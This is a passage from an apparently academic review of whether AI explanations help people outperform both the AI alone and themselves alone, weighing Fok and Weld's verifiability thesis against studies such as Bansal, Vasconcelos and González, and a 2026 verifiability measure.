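*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to judge language models by how well people do with them. The study tested four models, including three versions of GPT-3, on five tasks: conversation, question answering, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. Its main finding was that a model that does better alone doesn't always lead to better results when people use it.

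This doesn't by itself show that people using a model outperform both the model alone and people alone. If people do as well with a weak model as with a strong one, they may be getting little help from either. The setup also differs from an ordinary AI-advised decision, because the system responds to whatever the person types and may not recommend an answer. A GPT-3 response with no source gives the person little to check, so it isn't clear why Fok and Weld marked this study's explanations as verifiable.

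Vasconcelos and colleagues measured unaided accuracy on the mazes only in pilot studies, so the maze experiments, like the Quizbowl and Wikipedia studies, lack the comparison needed to establish complementary performance. Bowman and colleagues did report complementary performance.

### Cases that seem to contradict the thesis

Some teams outperformed both members without verifying the AI's answers, and others could have checked the answers but still didn't outperform both members. The table gives the main examples and how Fok and Weld would probably reply.

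| Case | Could people check the AI's answer from what it showed? | Did the team outperform both? | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and LSAT questions with the AI's confidence (Bansal and colleagues) | No | Yes | Explanations added nothing to the confidence |
| Incomes and professions with similar cases (Chen, Liao and colleagues) | No | Yes | Explanations occasionally expose obvious errors |
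| Statements divided between people and AI by confidence (Agarwal and colleagues) | No | Yes | The AI gave no explanations, and people did not make every decision |
| Hard mazes with written directions (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Yes | Not shown | Checking took too much effort |
| Claims with Wikipedia paragraphs (Si and colleagues) | Usually | No | Reading took a long time, and some evidence was missing |
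| Factual answers with links (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | Slightly, perhaps by chance | Most people never opened a link |

The replies about confidence are a convincing defence of the narrow claim, because in both cases the team gained from knowing which answers were more likely to be right, not from an explanation. But the same results refute the broad claim, because the teams outperformed both members even though the AI gave them no way to verify its advice. Fok and Weld's reply to the similar cases is weaker. They call such results rare, which concedes that an explanation can help without verifying anything, so "only" is too strong even for the narrow claim.

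The replies about effort are also plausible. Fok and Weld say that easier verification makes complementary performance more likely, but they never claim that a checkable answer guarantees success. They say that people's willingness to engage with an explanation also matters.

People sometimes accept wrong answers even when checking takes almost no effort. One question in González and colleagues' experiment asked how many baseball teams play in the National League. The AI answered 30 and showed evidence stating that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. Many people accepted the answer, apparently because the sentence contained both "30 teams" and "National League". Such misreadings made up about a third of the errors among people who had explanations. In most of the other errors, the evidence was related to the question but didn't answer it. For example,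 the AI named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but its evidence described him only as a Portuguese priest and friar.

### When a perfect check is enough

A team that can check AI advice perfectly, and does so, fails only on cases that both members get wrong. Such checking is sufficient for the team to outperform both members if each gets right at least one case that the other gets wrong. An imperfect check does not guarantee this.

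### Testing verifiability directly

Researchers could test the thesis directly by giving people the same cases and AI answers and varying only how easily the explanation lets them check the answers. They would also need to measure how people and the AI perform alone, and include a group that sees only the AI's confidence to tell whether the explanation adds anything.

Several experiments address part of this question. One compared highlighted paths with written directions through the same mazes, which isolated the effort of checking. González and colleagues compared evidence with confidence. In *QED* (2020), raters used a passage to judge 50 right and 50 wrong answers, sometimes with an explanation of how the passage led to the answer. González and colleagues describe the explanation's benefit as marginal. The raters already had the passage, so the explanation could only make the passage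 easier to use.

More recently, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a measure of how well a language model's written justification helps people judge its answer. They divide cases into four groups according to whether the answer is right and whether a judge can tell this from the answer alone. They then give the judge the justification and average the judge's accuracy over the four groups:

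*v* = ¼(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄).

Someone who accepts every answer scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones, so their *v* is 0.5 no matter how often the model is right. *v* is therefore close to the independent measure that the thesis needs, but it measures how accurately people judge answers, not how much effort judging them takes.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the justifications may have had no effect. The students had passed a mathematics test and could often work out the answer themselves, so they had less to gain from a justification.

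Zhu and colleagues used language models as judges for their larger comparisons. Among seven models, the most accurate tended to give the least verifiable justifications, mainly because judges had more trouble recognising these models' wrong answers. The stronger models' errors may have been on harder questions, and sorting cases by whether a judge could assess the answer alone only partly corrects for this. The judges also agreed only moderately with the students, so people might respond differently.

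Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting the justifications in a different style, or adding calibrated expressions of confidence, did not improve verifiability, but two methods that added information did. For mathematics, they compared a solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to reveal inconsistencies. For factual questions, they used the results of an external fact-check. These findings support the idea that an explanation has to give people something to check the answer against. But the study measured how well judges assessed the answers, not whether people using the improved justifications outperformed both the AI alone and their own unaided work.
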